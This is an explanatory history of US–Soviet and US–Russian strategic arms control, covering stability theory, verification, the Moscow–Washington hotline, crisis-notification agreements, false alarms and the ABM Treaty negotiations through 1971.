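# US–Soviet and US–Russian strategic arms control, from SALT to the end of New START

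## Strategic weapons and the aims of arms control before 1969

Between 1969 and 2026 the United States and the Soviet Union, and after 1991 Russia, negotiated limits on the nuclear weapons they aimed at each other and on defenses against them. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) came first and produced two agreements in 1972, one on missile defenses and one on offensive missiles. The later START treaties required cuts rather than only setting ceilings, and the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. American strategists worked out most of the ideas behind these agreements between about 1956 and 1961. President Lyndon Johnson tried and failed twice to open negotiations, in 1964 and from December 1966 until the end of his term.

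### Bombers, missiles and warheads

A strategic weapon is a nuclear weapon that can reach the other superpower's homeland from long range. The Soviet Union wanted the category to include American aircraft based in Europe, which could bomb Soviet territory, but the United States did not.

Three kinds of vehicle deliver these weapons. Heavy bombers take hours to reach their targets and commanders can recall them, but they are easy to destroy on the ground. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are based on land, many of them in underground concrete silos. They reach their targets in about half an hour and cannot be recalled. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) are the hardest to find before launch, though for most of the Cold War they were less accurate than ICBMs.

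A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires a missile. A warhead is the nuclear explosive that the missile or bomber carries. The first missiles had one warhead each, so the number of launchers was close to the number of warheads. Engineers then learned to put several warheads on one missile and send each to its own target, and the two numbers were no longer close. The United States began testing this technology, known as MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), in 1968.

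A missile's uses depend on its throw-weight and its accuracy. Throw-weight is the payload it can carry, which limits the number and size of its warheads. Accuracy is measured by circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of its warheads land. A large CEP hardly matters against a city, but a silo can survive anything except a close hit. Counterforce targeting, which means aiming at the other side's weapons rather than its cities, therefore requires accurate missiles and many warheads.

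### Why vulnerable forces are dangerous

In the mid-1950s, American retaliation depended on bombers at a limited number of air bases. Analysts at RAND, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, warned in 1956 that a well-planned surprise attack could keep the United States from launching a sizable counterattack. Strategists came to call such an attack a first strike and the weapons that would survive it the retaliatory force. The RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterring an attack "means being able to strike back in spite of it". He considered the peacetime size of an arsenal much less important than how much of it would survive an attack.

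The Air Force first tried to solve the problem by getting its bombers into the air faster. By October 1957 its Strategic Air Command was keeping as many as a third of them ready to take off within fifteen minutes. As the historian Wilson recounts in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), this created a new danger, because crews might take off on a false alarm. Under a procedure called "fail-safe", the bombers would fly to a set point and go on only if they received a further order. In April 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles recognized that Soviet officers watching the bombers approach could not know that they would turn back, and might launch their own. That same month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how the two countries' bombers might meet over the Arctic, and each side would take the other's bombers as proof that war had begun.

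The economist Thomas Schelling modeled this fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which examined how a small chance of attack might grow as each side feared what the other feared. To take invented numbers, suppose a government rates its loss at 80 in a war it starts, 100 in a war the enemy starts, and zero if peace continues. It then does better to strike only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 80 percent likely. If the enemy's weapons are so exposed that a first strike would destroy most of them and cut the loss from 80 to 40, the threshold drops to 40 percent. The enemy can make the same calculation and knows that its rival is making it, so each side's reason to strike becomes a reason for the other. If both sides protect their weapons, the two losses are close again, and a government gains by striking only if it is almost certain that the enemy will attack.

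The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), objected that this kind of reasoning leaves out how a government expects to fare if peace lasts. In the example, a government that expects peace to bring a loss of 30 instead of zero would strike at a probability of about 14 percent, even if nobody's weapons changed. Jervis also found it hard to name a war that both sides would have called off immediately after it started. The theory covers one path to war, and historically not the most common, but he still thought it largely right for nuclear war, whose costs are so great that it is hard to see anyone starting one without believing it inevitable.

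### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a state in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more weapons. Schelling's formulation in *The strategy of conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) covers only crises, and requires immunity to false alarm and no temptation to launch a deliberate surprise attack.

By this definition, a weapon that can destroy cities but not missiles is safer than one accurate enough to destroy both, because it gives neither side a reason to fire first. Schelling, in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), compared two forces that could destroy only cities to an exchange of hostages. According to Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the theory's followers came to condemn large, accurate ICBMs and anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which comprise the interceptors, launchers and radars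 meant to destroy incoming warheads. Both could weaken the other side's retaliation. They approved of missile submarines because these were hard to destroy.

Analysts still disagree about whether weapons can be sorted this way. Maurer reports that critics say weapons do not divide into stabilizing and destabilizing kinds, or that a government cannot tell which kind its rival is deploying. Schelling had conceded much of this in 1960. He wrote that a reconnaissance satellite might warn a defender or find targets for an attacker, and that by the time negotiators agreed on what to ban, new evidence might weigh against banning it.

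Wilson questions the strategists' motives. Wohlstetter was recommending protected bombers in 1956, two years before Schelling introduced the idea of stability, and in Wilson's account strategists then attached the idea to policies they had already chosen. He added in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), that these advisers represented weapons contractors and other military institutions, always argued for more weapons research, and dismissed disarmament as unrealistic. The dates support his order of events. They do not disprove the argument about exposed bombers, but they are a reason for caution when an official defends a particular weapon as "stabilizing".

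### Three aims that can conflict

Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave arms control its usual definition in their book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In a passage that Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reprints, they name three interests that enemies share: avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of war if it comes. These aims do not necessarily require fewer weapons, and Schelling pointed out that under the new thinking arms control could cost more than going without it.

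Schelling had already shown how the aims can conflict. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate convincingly, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. The first three columns below follow his example. The last adds a case where both sides have the same number of missiles and the attacker fires all of them.

| Missiles on the defending side | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker must fire | Survivors if forces are equal |
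|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | one half | about 200 | 100 |
| 400 | three quarters | about 800 | 200 |
| 800 | seven eighths | about 2,400 | 400 |

The number of shots an attacker needs grows faster than the defender's force, because every further halving of the survivors takes another full round of shots. A treaty that cut both sides from 800 missiles to 200 would save money and reduce the destruction in a war, but it would therefore also make a first strike more feasible. This reasoning assumes that each missile carries one warhead. If each carries several accurate warheads, an attacker can destroy more missiles than it uses, and large equal forces no longer give the same protection.

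Schelling and Halperin argued, in a passage Jervis quotes, that if the fear of escalation to total war helps to prevent local wars, an agreement that reduces this fear may make local wars more likely. They thought this could be a risk worth accepting. It was an awkward risk for the United States, which had promised to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary, a policy known as extended deterrence. A Soviet force that no American strike could disarm made that promise harder to believe. Schelling answered that limited nuclear reprisals would remain a credible threat. Jervis answered that the possibility of any fighting in Europe running out of control was deterrent enough. Despite these arguments, the United States still wanted some advantage over the Soviet Union.

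### What satellites could count

Schelling and Halperin wrote just as photographic satellites were coming into use. Earlier disarmament proposals had stalled over inspection, because the Soviet government would not admit foreign inspectors and the United States would not rely on Soviet assurances. Satellites partly solved this problem by letting each country check the other's compliance without sending anyone there. Diplomats later called the satellites, radars and listening posts a state uses for this purpose its "national technical means".

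By the mid-1960s, analysts could use reconnaissance satellites to count large objects that took a long time to build. A silo required a big excavation, which was visible for months before a missile went into it. Submarines, bomber bases and large radars were also hard to hide. In October 1966, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had begun building more ICBM launchers than Washington had expected.

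Neither side could see the missiles in the other's factories and storage sites, or directly observe a missile's accuracy or the number of warheads under its nose cone. Flight tests revealed some of this, because a missile under test transmits data on its performance, called telemetry, which the other side could intercept and use to infer payload and behavior. But a test showed what a type of missile could do, not what a particular missile in a silo carried. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, describes the argument this caused in Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, insisted that a ban on testing multiple warheads would need inspectors on Soviet soil, although there was evidence that satellites could monitor it. According to a July 1968 intelligence estimate, the United States could detect the tests, but once the missiles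 were in service it could not tell those with several warheads from those with one.

The first agreements limited launchers because both sides could see them. Later treaties limited warheads through counting rules, which attributed a number of warheads to each missile or bomber regardless of how many it actually carried. If a missile carries fewer warheads than it has room for, stored warheads could be returned to it. This is called upload, and a satellite photograph would not show it.

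### The approach to parity and the 1964 freeze

In 1962 the United States had two to three hundred ICBMs and the Soviet Union fewer than a hundred. President Richard Nixon later remembered an American superiority of ten to one during that year's Cuban missile crisis, though the ratio depends on whether one counts only missiles or also the weapons bombers could carry. The American ICBM force leveled off at 1,054 in the late 1960s. In December 1966 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 launchers by the middle of 1968. Soviet construction exceeded that forecast, and by the end of 1969 the Soviet Union had more than a thousand ICBMs, roughly as many as the United States. The United States kept its lead in submarine missiles and heavy bombers.

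In January 1964, early in this build-up, Johnson made his first proposal, a freeze on strategic nuclear delivery vehicles, at the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Conference in Geneva. The State Department's *Summary of Actions* from a meeting that June lists four questions about verification that American officials had still not settled: what controls to apply to launchers, how far to limit research and prototype testing, which ABM systems to include, and whether spot inspections needed aerial surveillance. The proposal never got far enough for these questions to matter. Hansard (1964) records a British minister telling Parliament in July that there had been no progress because the Russians would not accept the freeze. Kieninger's explanation is that the Soviet Union was behind, and a freeze would have made American superiority permanent.

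### Political motives and the cancelled talks of 1968

Parity removed that obstacle but does not explain why the two governments wanted an agreement. In *What History Can Teach* (2020), the historian James Cameron argues that the search for strategic stability is too narrow an explanation, and that the superpowers used arms control to contain three threats to a world they jointly dominated.

Cameron, following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, traces the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961 largely to Soviet fear of a West Germany with nuclear weapons. After the Cuban crisis, the American and Soviet governments set up a hotline and, in August 1963, concluded the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, which made it much harder for any new country to develop a bomb. It also carried an unwritten bargain that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviet Union would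 leave West Berlin alone.

China's nuclear test in October 1964 showed that a poor country could build the bomb. McNamara thought that as many as seven countries besides West Germany might soon do so. Both superpowers stood to lose influence over states with their own arsenals, and in 1966 they compromised on nuclear arrangements within NATO to clear the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The remaining threat Cameron identifies was unrest inside each bloc. France, West Germany, Romania and Czechoslovakia were all seeking more freedom to act, and the Vietnam War was turning Americans against the cost of the Cold War.

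The argument helps explain why negotiators counted weapons but left accuracy and other destabilizing technology unchecked, as Schelling complained in 1985. That result is strange if stability was the only goal, but much less so if American leaders also had to persuade allies that the United States kept an edge. Cameron's evidence is strongest for the treaties of 1963 and 1968, where motives concerning Germany and the spread of nuclear weapons appear in the bargaining itself. On strategic arms, he has more evidence of American worries than of Soviet ones, and Maurer notes that historians have few Soviet documents to work with.

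Johnson made his second attempt in December 1966, after the Soviet Union had begun building an ABM system around Moscow, when he proposed talks on freezing both offensive and defensive arms. Premier Aleksey Kosygin agreed in principle early in 1967 but avoided the subject when they met at Glassboro, New Jersey, that June. According to Kieninger, the Soviet leaders wanted parity first. On 21 June 1968 Kosygin wrote that his government was ready for a more concrete exchange of views. American departments spent the summer agreeing on a negotiating position for talks due to start in the autumn.

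On the night of 20 August, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia to end its reforms, and the talks did not take place. Cameron counts unrest like Czechoslovakia's among the reasons for arms control, but in this case it stopped arms control. Johnson kept trying to arrange a summit even after Nixon won the November election, but Nixon let Moscow know that he would not be bound by anything Johnson signed. That month Clark Clifford, Johnson's last secretary of defense, guessed that a new administration might need a year to get back to the same point. The talks opened in November 1969.

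## Hotlines and agreements on accidents and crises since 1963

In 1963, nine years before they first limited any strategic weapon, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline so they could send each other messages faster. In later agreements they promised to report nuclear accidents and missile tests, and to consult if nuclear war seemed possible. None of these agreements limited the size of either arsenal, but some have outlasted the arms limitation treaties.

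### The 1963 link

On 26 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President John F. Kennedy a long letter that hinted at a settlement. The American embassy in Moscow had to translate, encode and cable it in sections, and the last section reached the State Department about eleven hours after the embassy received the letter. The next morning, before Kennedy had replied, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter with tougher terms. Khrushchev also used radio to announce that he accepted a deal, because the diplomatic route was too slow. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle.

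*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a direct line to 1958, when Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested it to American officials. The United States formally proposed a link in April 1962, but negotiations stalled until after the Cuban missile crisis that October. The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, which Kennedy (1963) called "a limited but practical step forward", and the link opened on 30 August.

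The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters rather than telephones. Officials feared that leaders speaking live might lose their tempers, phrase something badly or be mistranslated, and written messages gave each side time to think. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and each government supplied the other with machines for its own alphabet. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup.

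The cable crossed four other countries, so the messages needed encryption, but neither government wanted to show the other its own ciphers. They used tapes of random characters instead. The sending machine combined each character of the message with the next one on its tape, and the receiving machine reversed the operation with an identical tape. An eavesdropper cannot break this cipher as long as the tapes stay secret and are never reused. Under the annex to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which FAS reprints, each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and passed the matching copies to the other's embassy in its capital.

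Operators have tested the hotline every hour since it opened (Maranzani, *In Case of Emergency*, 2013). The cable was its weak point, and a Danish bulldozer driver and a Finnish farmer each cut it by accident. In 1971 the governments agreed to add satellite circuits. They added fax in 1984, which let them send maps. From 2007 they added e-mail and a chat channel for the operators.

### What the leaders used it for in 1967 and 1973

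According to FAS's *Hotline*, the United States wanted to reserve the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation. The first such emergency came on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt and began the Six-Day War. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that a message from Kosygin reached Washington at 7:59 that morning. An archivist's note to Kosygin's *Original hotline message* (1967) puts Johnson's reply at 8:57. By 10 June the two leaders had exchanged nineteen messages, or twenty counting a telegram between their foreign ministers that the Americans repeated over the line.

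Kosygin's first message asked Johnson to restrain Israel and offered nothing specific in return. Simon and Simon point out that it could have gone through an embassy a few hours later without harm. They suspect Soviet leaders drafted it before the war to gain time for their Arab allies. One reason for their suspicion is that it mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan were already fighting. The evidence is circumstantial, and they concede that Moscow may not yet have known about the other fronts.

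The next day, the hotline helped little because both governments were slow to use it. The Politburo, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, settled its position overnight, but Kosygin's message did not go out for another ten hours. By then the two countries' ambassadors at the United Nations had reached the same deadlock. Johnson took another five hours to answer, and his ambassador in New York gave the Soviet ambassador the contents of the reply before it could affect Moscow's instructions. A Soviet deputy foreign minister finally telephoned New York on an open line to say that new orders were coming.

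Johnson's reply did end one Soviet accusation. Soviet newspapers had claimed that American aircraft joined the Israeli attack, and American diplomats had complained without result. Johnson told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". Soviet commanders then checked with their ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed that no American aircraft had taken part, and the Soviet press stopped repeating the claim. Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American diplomats kept rebutting the claim after Moscow had dropped it.

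On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson used the hotline to explain that American aircraft were flying toward the ship only to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. This is the clearest example of the hotline working as intended, since the Soviet or Egyptian military could easily have misread the flights.

The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria. Kosygin warned that unless Israel stopped, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". The leaders exchanged six messages in a little over three hours. Johnson assured Kosygin that Israel had accepted a ceasefire and asked him to contact Syria, where the United States no longer had an embassy. Kosygin did so. Johnson made no threat over the line, but he ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, where Soviet ships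 would see it. The fighting stopped that day.

Simon and Simon give most of the credit to the calm American response and note that Kosygin used the hotline to deliver an ultimatum. They also found that the hotline's speed had a drawback. A Soviet intelligence officer had orders to sound out an American official about how the United States would react to Soviet intervention, but their lunch took place too late to inform the Soviet leaders. Nobody knows whether those leaders would have intervened, so the messages may have prevented a clash or may only have coincided with the end of the war.

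In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and on the 23rd the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained over the hotline that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. Nixon answered the same day. The following evening Brezhnev proposed sending American and Soviet troops to enforce the ceasefire, and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise consider acting alone. He sent this more serious message through the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, rather than over the hotline, and Dobrynin read it to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger by telephone. Kissinger and other senior officials met without Nixon and raised the alert level of American forces worldwide before midnight. They delivered a written reply in Nixon's name early the next morning, nearly eight hours after Dobrynin's call. The crisis eased when Egypt dropped its request for superpower troops.

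### Duties to notify and promises to consult

Between 1971 and 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements on when they had to contact each other. Some provisions require a government to report specific events, while others only commit the two sides to talk.

| Agreement | What each side must report | When the sides must talk |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | An unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon; unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems, if this could create a risk of nuclear war; planned missile launches beyond national territory toward the other country | When questions arise about carrying out the agreement |
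| Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | Nothing specific | Urgently, if a risk of nuclear war appears |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Nothing new; the centers carry notices that other agreements require | At least once a year, about the centers' work |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | Every launch of an ICBM or SLBM, at least 24 hours ahead, with the planned date, launch area and impact area | When questions arise about carrying out the agreement |
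| Strategic exercises agreement, 1989 | One major exercise involving heavy bombers each year, at least 14 days ahead | No separate promise |

A requirement to give notice of missile launches is easy to verify. If a satellite or radar detects a missile test and no notice has arrived, the other side has broken the agreement. The notice is also immediately useful, because the officers watching for an attack know to expect a launch and where the missile should land.

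The promise to consult in the 1973 agreement is much harder to enforce, because each government decides for itself whether a risk of nuclear war exists. The Soviet Union had wanted a mutual pledge not to use nuclear weapons. Such a pledge would have undercut the American promise to defend Western Europe with them, so Kissinger, working with a British diplomat, turned the draft into a general commitment to avoid confrontation. Brezhnev and Nixon signed it in June 1973. In October, Soviet leaders learned several days in advance that Egypt and Syria would attack Israel. They flew Soviet families out of both countries but did not warn Washington. The United States then put its forces on alert without consulting Moscow, and each side could argue that it had kept the agreement.

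The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers exchange routine messages on standard forms around the clock and leave crisis talks to the hotline and the embassies. US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner promoted the idea from the early 1980s, and the centers opened in 1988, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defense ministry. Notifications under later treaties, including New START, also went through the centers.

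### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system. Officers checked satellite and radar reports, which showed no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false, but fighter aircraft had already taken off. Nobody called Moscow, and five days later, after reports had appeared in the press, Brezhnev sent President Jimmy Carter a message saying there should be no errors in such matters.

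On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one American ICBM launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would begin a war with only five missiles, and ground radars showed nothing. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation, so it is uncertain how close this came to disaster. The Soviet government did not tell Washington, and the incident became public only in the 1990s.

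The 1971 agreement covered false readings on warning systems only if they could create a risk of nuclear war, and each government judged that for itself. A hotline message would have been of little use anyway, because messages were slow. Johnson's first hotline reply in 1967 took about twice as long as an ICBM's flight. Even an instant denial would have proved little, since a government that had launched an attack would also deny it. The officers had to get reliable sensors and a second source of evidence from their own side.

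Advance notice can prevent some of these alarms if it reaches the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after informing Russia, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint center in Moscow where officers from both countries would share data from their warning systems. The center would have given each side a second source of evidence, but it never opened.

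### Unanswered calls between the United States and China

The United States and China set up a line between their leaders in 1998 and a telephone link between their defense ministries in 2008. Chinese officials have repeatedly failed to answer American calls during crises. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Bill Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin to apologize, but Jiang did not take a call for a week. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, which made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. The American ambassador spent hours calling Chinese officials who would not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

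These refusals were at least partly deliberate. In 2023, Chinese officials blamed the United States for not creating the right atmosphere for a conversation. Many American analysts add that Beijing thinks crisis channels make it less risky for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China. They also say that Chinese officers cannot speak until the party leadership has settled a position. The Soviet delays of 1967 had a similar cause, but Kosygin wanted to talk. The same problem could defeat proposals for a channel between China and the United States on AI incidents.

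### The channels that remain in 2026

Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said in June 2026 that the US–Russian hotlines were working and that Russia would keep the arrangements on ballistic missile launches and large strategic exercises, according to Life.ru's *Горячие линии работают* (2026). In August the Russian foreign ministry rejected an appeal by the United States and forty other states for 24 hours' notice of missile and space launches. The ministry replied that Russia already exchanges such notices with the United States and that the appeal concerned countries without a similar arrangement, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

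Much less remains of the regular contact that arms control once provided. New START required data exchanges and a joint commission, as NTI's *The End of New START* describes, but Russia stopped taking part in both three years before the treaty expired. Ryabkov said in May that the two governments were holding no dialogue on strategic stability. On 19 November Presidents Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but gave no time frame (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

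## The ABM Treaty and the case for limiting defenses

The ABM Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, barred each country from defending its national territory against ballistic missiles and allowed each to protect only two small areas. Five years earlier, at Glassboro, Kosygin had rejected the American argument that defenses were dangerous. But by 1970 Soviet negotiators were willing to give up almost all missile defenses, which surprised the American officials who had proposed it.

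### Why a defense can provoke more missiles

In late 1966 the Soviet Union was building an ABM system around Moscow, and the Joint Chiefs wanted an American one. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara expected the Moscow system to have 96 launchers by 1970 or 1971. The American system, Nike-X, would have two chances to hit each incoming warhead. Long-range Spartan missiles would meet it above the atmosphere. Short-range Sprint missiles would engage it only when it was about 25 miles away, after the air had slowed the lighter decoys and exposed the real warheads. Both interceptors carried nuclear explosives.

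McNamara opposed using Nike-X to protect cities from a Soviet attack. He argued that American security rested on what he called assured destruction. In the September 1967 *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara (1967) defined this as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. He believed that the Soviet government wanted the same ability. A defense of American cities would threaten that Soviet ability most if the United States struck first, because the defense would then face only the surviving Soviet missiles. Soviet planners had to prepare for that case, so they would add missiles until enough could get through.

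His memorandum estimated American deaths in a nuclear war in 1976, in millions. He assumed the Soviet Union would respond to the smaller defense by adding 200 mobile missiles and to the larger one by adding 650.

| American defense | Soviet first strike, no Soviet response | Soviet first strike, Soviet response | US first strike, no Soviet response | US first strike, Soviet response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
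| None | 100 | – | 80 | – |
| 25 cities, about $10 billion | 15 | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| 50 cities, about $19 billion | 10 | 75 | 5 | 70 |

McNamara concluded that the defense would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense" once the Soviets responded to it. By his own figures, the larger system would still save 25 million lives in a Soviet first strike, although he warned that small changes in the attack would alter those figures greatly.

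The argument for limiting defenses was that they would speed up the arms race and tempt someone to start a war. American officials were almost certain of the first danger but less worried about the second. Cleveland (1967), in *Statement by Ambassador Cleveland at Special Meeting of the Council*, told the NATO allies that no foreseeable defense was good enough for either side to expect to escape serious damage, even by striking first.

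### What each added warhead costs

To see how the race would work, suppose an attacker fires 1,000 warheads and the defender fires two interceptors at each. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of success, a warhead has a 9 percent chance (0.3 × 0.3) of getting past both, so 90 warheads arrive.

If the attacker adds 100 warheads and the defender adds nothing, the new warheads meet no interceptors and 190 arrive. Adding 200 interceptors, two for each new warhead, reduces that number to 99. Getting back to 90 requires a third interceptor for each of 143 warheads. The defender therefore has to add about 343 interceptors to offset 100 warheads, or 3.4 for each.

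By McNamara's figures, expanding the 25-city system to 50 cities added 6,200 interceptors and $9.5 billion, or about $1.5 million per interceptor including radars. At that price, the defender pays about $5 million for each warhead the attacker adds. In an earlier draft memorandum to Johnson, McNamara put the cost of deploying a new American ICBM at $15 million, excluding development. If that missile carries one warhead, the attacker pays three times as much as the defender. If it carries six, the number McNamara's analysts imagined on a large Soviet missile, each warhead costs $2.5 million, half the defender's cost. The cost advantage of offense therefore depended heavily on MIRV.

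The example favors the defender because it assumes that interceptors fail independently. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could blind a radar and disable every interceptor that relied on it. Cheap decoys could use up interceptors. The defender also had to divide its Sprint missiles among cities in advance, while the attacker could concentrate on a few.

McNamara's own cost comparison depended on how many American deaths the Soviet Union thought it had to threaten. If 22 million were enough, the Soviet Union could offset every four dollars of American spending with one of its own. At 44 million the two sides would spend the same, and at 66 million the Soviet Union would spend $1.67 for every American dollar. His earlier memorandum put the cost of the 200 mobile missiles at about $10 billion and the 650 at about $20 billion, roughly what the American defenses would cost. These figures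 do not show that offense was always cheaper, and McNamara's case rested more on his belief that the Soviet Union would pay whatever was necessary. He also expected the American cost to rise, since estimates for such systems were usually 50 to 100 percent too low.

### The argument in Washington and at Glassboro

Johnson heard arguments for and against missile defense in December 1966. The *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) record General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, saying that nobody could predict the Soviet response with confidence. He argued that any response would divert Soviet money from other uses and that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives. McNamara answered that it was "inconceivable" that the Soviet Union would not react. Later in the meeting, General John McConnell of the Air Force, arguing for a new ICBM, said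 that spending $2.5 million on offense could make the Soviets spend $80 million on defense. McNamara replied that he had been making the same point about ABMs.

A month later five present and former government science advisers all opposed a large system. According to the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), Herbert York, a former Pentagon research director, said a defense would save lives if it were the last move in the arms race, but that it would not be the last move. McNamara warned that a system would be almost impossible to stop once begun. He thought protecting 25 cities would eventually cost $40 billion over ten years. Johnson put off deployment and sought talks.

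President Johnson took McNamara to Glassboro in June 1967 to persuade Kosygin to limit missile defenses. Read summarized the talks in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. Kosygin said that offensive weapons were the real source of tension. Over lunch McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons, but Kosygin suspected that the Americans wanted to limit only defenses. He complained of a "commercial approach" and said later that day that he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. He also saw little prospect of disarmament while the Vietnam War continued.

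Not all Soviet leaders dismissed the argument. In a conversation recorded that August, a Soviet official indicated that his government had debated the question at length (National Security Archive, 1967). He thought McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone, because the large audience at lunch had inhibited him.

In his September speech McNamara described an "action-reaction phenomenon" that fueled the arms race, and then endorsed a light defense against China. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) recounts the criticism that followed. Wohlstetter called the idea a "portentous tautology". Harold Brown, who served on the American SALT delegation and later as secretary of defense, said that the Soviets built up whether or not the United States did. His remark fits the late 1960s, when the Soviet ICBM force kept growing after the American one had stopped. The reaction to defenses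 is easier to document on the American side. The United States spent about $1.2 billion over five or six years on decoys and other devices to get past Soviet defenses, and it sped up the Poseidon submarine missile partly in case those defenses spread.

### From Safeguard to an agreement

In 1969 Nixon replaced Johnson's light system with Safeguard, which was planned to have twelve sites and defend against accidental launches and a small Chinese attack. Some of the sites would also protect American ICBMs. In August the Senate split evenly over funding Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in favor.

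The White House had not adopted McNamara's theory. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) reproduces Kissinger's advice to Nixon that May. Kissinger thought an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest" because it would help the Soviet Union retaliate after an American first strike, and he doubted that a president facing heavier retaliation would be as firm in a crisis. He and Nixon wanted Safeguard partly to trade it for limits on Soviet missiles.

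When the talks began in November 1969, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, voiced concern that ABM systems were destabilizing. Kissinger still expected the Soviet government to want a limited defense against other countries' missiles. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed that each side defend only its capital. Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped him get money for Safeguard, but the Soviet delegation was interested. By 28 April Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird was worried about what Congress would do if it found out. The Soviets confirmed their position in August. A year later Kissinger said, "I can't understand how it happened that we accepted NCA", using the official abbreviation for defending the capital.

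The offer was good for the Soviet Union, which could keep the system it was building around Moscow. The United States had no such system around Washington and would have had to abandon its planned work at missile fields in North Dakota and Montana. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reported in August 1970 that the Soviets had already scaled back their plans for Moscow, probably because they realized that a determined attack could overwhelm the system. Accepting the offer therefore did not prove that Soviet leaders now agreed with McNamara. Better evidence came in late 1971, when their delegation proposed a ban on defending national territory. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, took this as a sign that they accepted mutual deterrence.

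By then the White House was trying to abandon its own proposal. In March 1971 it asked for four American sites at missile fields against one Soviet site at Moscow, which the Soviet negotiators thought absurd. It later asked for three and then two. Kissinger admitted privately in August that he had "no military rationale" for the missile sites. He kept them in the proposal because the administration had asked Congress for the money and because he thought they put pressure on Moscow.

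Talks on a single agreement covering both offense and defense had meanwhile stalled, partly over American aircraft in Europe. Kissinger and Dobrynin secretly negotiated a compromise without the American delegation. On 20 May 1971 Nixon announced that the two governments would negotiate a separate ABM agreement and, alongside it, limits on offensive weapons.

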